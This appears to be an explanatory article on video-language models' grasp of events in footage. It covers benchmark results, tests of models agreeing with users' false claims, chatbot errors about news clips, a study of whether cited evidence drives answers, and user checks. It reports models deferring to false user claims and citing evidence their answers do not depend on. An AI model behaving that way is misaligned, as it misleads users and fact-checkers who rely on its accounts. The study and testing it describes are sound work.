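People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, scored 39.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4% when shown one frame of video per second. The scoring is strict, because a multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option whatever order the options are in. The 34 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

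Software that samples one frame per second can miss a short event. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 38.3% at five frames per second, but it was 36.6% at 16. The open models that the researchers examined fail mainly for reasons other than missing frames. Human reviewers judged that frames sampled at eight per second contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

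A correct answer does not prove that the model saw the event. Removing the frames that showed the decisive events reduced Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 30.7% to 15.7%, but the model could still answer some questions from the surrounding scene or by luck. Similarly, a model could describe a collision correctly from the positions of the damaged cars.

Long recordings seem to be even harder. Seed-2.0 Pro scored above 41% on videos shorter than 20 seconds and 4.8% on those longer than three minutes, although few videos were that long.

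### False claims from the user

The person asking can also give the model a wrong expectation. Sethuraman and colleagues tested this with false claims about 186 first-person recordings, presenting each claim as a video expert's observation. Each claim swapped the order of two events, changed an action, reversed a change of state or altered an object. The model had to agree or disagree.

People rejected 89.6% of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, all below chance. The gap between people and Gemini was larger for claims about order (96.2% for people and 81.4% for Gemini) than for claims about similar actions, such as slicing and mincing (80.0% and 77.1%).

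Because every claim was false, a model that always disagreed would score 100%. The test needs a matching set of true claims, which Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge it lacks. Suppose a model rejects 30% of the false claims. If it also rejects 30% of true ones, its answers don't depend on whether a claim is true. If it rejects only 2% of true ones, it can tell many true claims from false ones but is reluctant to disagree. The published scores don't show which case applies, or whether a model defers to users in particular or tends to agree with any statement.

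Training models to follow instructions may make them more likely to agree with false claims. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the false claims before this training and 29.1% after it.

The wording of a prompt can also reduce the influence of the video. Sethuraman and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities when it received a real video and when it received random noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, was 1.98 with a neutral prompt and 0.10 with one that suggested an answer. With the suggestive prompt, the model would have begun its reply in almost the same way if it had received noise instead of the video. They measured this in only one model.

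### Errors about news footage

Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many cases in which chatbots gave wrong information about news footage. Some of the errors are about what a clip shows, but most are about where and when it was recorded and whether it is authentic.

After the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok said that a verified clip of a passer-by confronting an attacker was an old video of a man climbing a palm tree, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that Grok also said a branch had fallen on a parked car, and that it referred to searches for the clip's location. Grok may therefore have based its answer on search results about another video instead of the frames, so the case is weak evidence of how well it follows events.

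Grok also attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone, and retracted the claim only after a user pressed it to reconsider. The retraction offers limited reassurance, because a model that changes its answer when pressed may also do so when the user is wrong.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found 39 major chatbot errors in a trial it published in August. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT and three Gemini models mistook footage of a London march in September 2025 for a march in May 2026. Grok labelled an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. A few errors were closer to misdescriptions, such as when Grok mistook a community event in Blackburn for a council meeting.

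OpenAI and Google objected to the trial's methods, including its use of links instead of uploaded files and of older models through the companies' programming interfaces. A chatbot that receives only a link may never process the video. The trial is still relevant to people who give chatbots links, but it is not a clean test of video understanding, and its list of errors does not show how often chatbots make them.

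Models that followed events more accurately would still make most of their errors about where footage came from. A burning building can look much the same in Glasgow and Tel Aviv, and identifying the city may take a street sign, an earlier upload or a second recording. Some errors involve still images, which contain no movement to follow. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that Google's AI summaries failed in searches using screenshots from at least ten misleading news videos. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok called an altered photograph authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

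These cases are a good reason not to rely on a chatbot alone to check footage. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that social media users turned to chatbots for verification during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and got more falsehoods.

There is little field evidence, however, on whether models get the order or causes of events wrong. In none of these news cases was that the main error. Such errors may be rare, but they would be easy to overlook. Fact-checkers mostly investigate false captions, and a plausible description with two events in the wrong order seems correct until someone compares it with the recording.

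### Models that cite their evidence

A model can make its account easier to check by naming the moments on which it relies. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the evidence it cites. They trained small models, with two to three billion parameters, to support each step of their reasoning with a time span and a box around part of the picture. They then did the following:

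1. The model answers a question and cites its evidence.
2. Software blacks out the cited boxes, and the model answers again.
3. Software instead blacks out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames, and the model answers again.
4. The researchers compare how many correct answers become wrong in each case.

On CLEVRER, a benchmark of simulated collisions, blacking out the cited boxes made 9.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for blacking out other areas. On NExT-QA, which uses real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so the answers hardly depended on the cited boxes. The usual check on citations, which compares the boxes with the location of the named object, would not have revealed this. On NExT-QA, 60% to 62% of the cited boxes closely matched where detection software found the object, compared with 17% to 19% of randomly placed boxes.

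The models may have ignored the evidence they cited, or they may have used it and found the same content elsewhere in the video when it disappeared. Repetition across frames explains at least part of the result, since the named objects were visible in 14 of 16 frames on average, while a citation covered only two frames. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid the named objects in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they hid areas of the same size elsewhere.

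The training could also have produced this result. The model that wrote the NExT-QA training examples already had the correct answers, and nearly all the examples the researchers inspected only located and described things. The findings may therefore not apply to larger models or models trained differently. They show that a model can cite the right object at the right time without its answer depending on that evidence. An accurate time is still useful to someone who only wants to verify the account.

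### Checks that a user can run

Some of the researchers' methods also work on a single recording. The table lists five checks.

| Check | What it can reveal | What passing does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the clip | An account based on the usual course of events | That the model noticed brief details |
| Submit a blank clip | An answer based on the question alone | That the model follows events when there are some |
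| Ask neutrally | A tendency to agree with the user | That the model's own expectations are correct |
| Ask for times | Invented or misplaced events | That the account is complete |
| Have a person watch the decisive seconds | A wrong description of those seconds | That the place and date are right |

The user should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model cannot repeat its earlier account. For the reversed and blank clips, the user should also remove the sound and any captions, because either could reveal the answer.

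**Reversing the clip** is a useful check only if the event would look different backward, like a car pulling out of a driveway. It helps to submit the original twice first, since a model's account can vary even when the clip doesn't. If the account stays the same after reversal, that suggests the model isn't following the order of events. But a model can pass this check and still make related mistakes. On DyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most reversible actions in both directions but failed most pairs about direction of movement.

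**A blank clip** used to check a model should be as long as the real one, because length can affect the result. In tests by Sethuraman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 9.3% of ten-second black videos and 1.0% of 45-second ones. A model that fails this check may still describe the real clip correctly, since Gemini did much better on videos that contained events.

The user can ask a neutral question, such as "What did the two drivers do?", instead of "The red car ran the light, didn't it?" They can also put a claim and its opposite to the model in separate conversations, which includes a true claim that the test by Sethuraman and colleagues lacked. If the model agrees with both, its answers depend on the wording. However, the model may miss the event if the question is very general, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found many more incidents when it had a list. It is therefore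 best to start with an open question and then ask about specific events, including some that the user knows did not happen.

**Timestamps** in a model's report let the user go straight to the relevant part of the recording. A model may give a time for an event that never happened, so a precise time is not evidence that the event occurred. Timestamps can also improve the analysis. *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026) describes the winning entry in a competition on CCTV footage of accidents. The system scans the whole clip with timestamps printed on the frames, examines the seconds around the estimated collision more closely, and then uses one frame to locate the impact. A user can do something similar by resubmitting only the few seconds around the event. Slowing them down gives the model more frames of the event if the software samples at a fixed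 rate, but it also makes the movement look slower.

**Watching the decisive seconds** tests the model's account directly, whereas the other checks mostly test the model. It is better to watch before reading the account, which could influence the viewer, and to replay the seconds slowly, because people also miss things. If the model left out the event altogether, the account will have no timestamp for it, and someone has to watch the rest of the recording.

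A model that passes the same check on 20 clips in a row could still fail on up to about one clip in seven, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate assumes that the 20 clips resemble the ones that matter, which they will not if they all show ordinary events.
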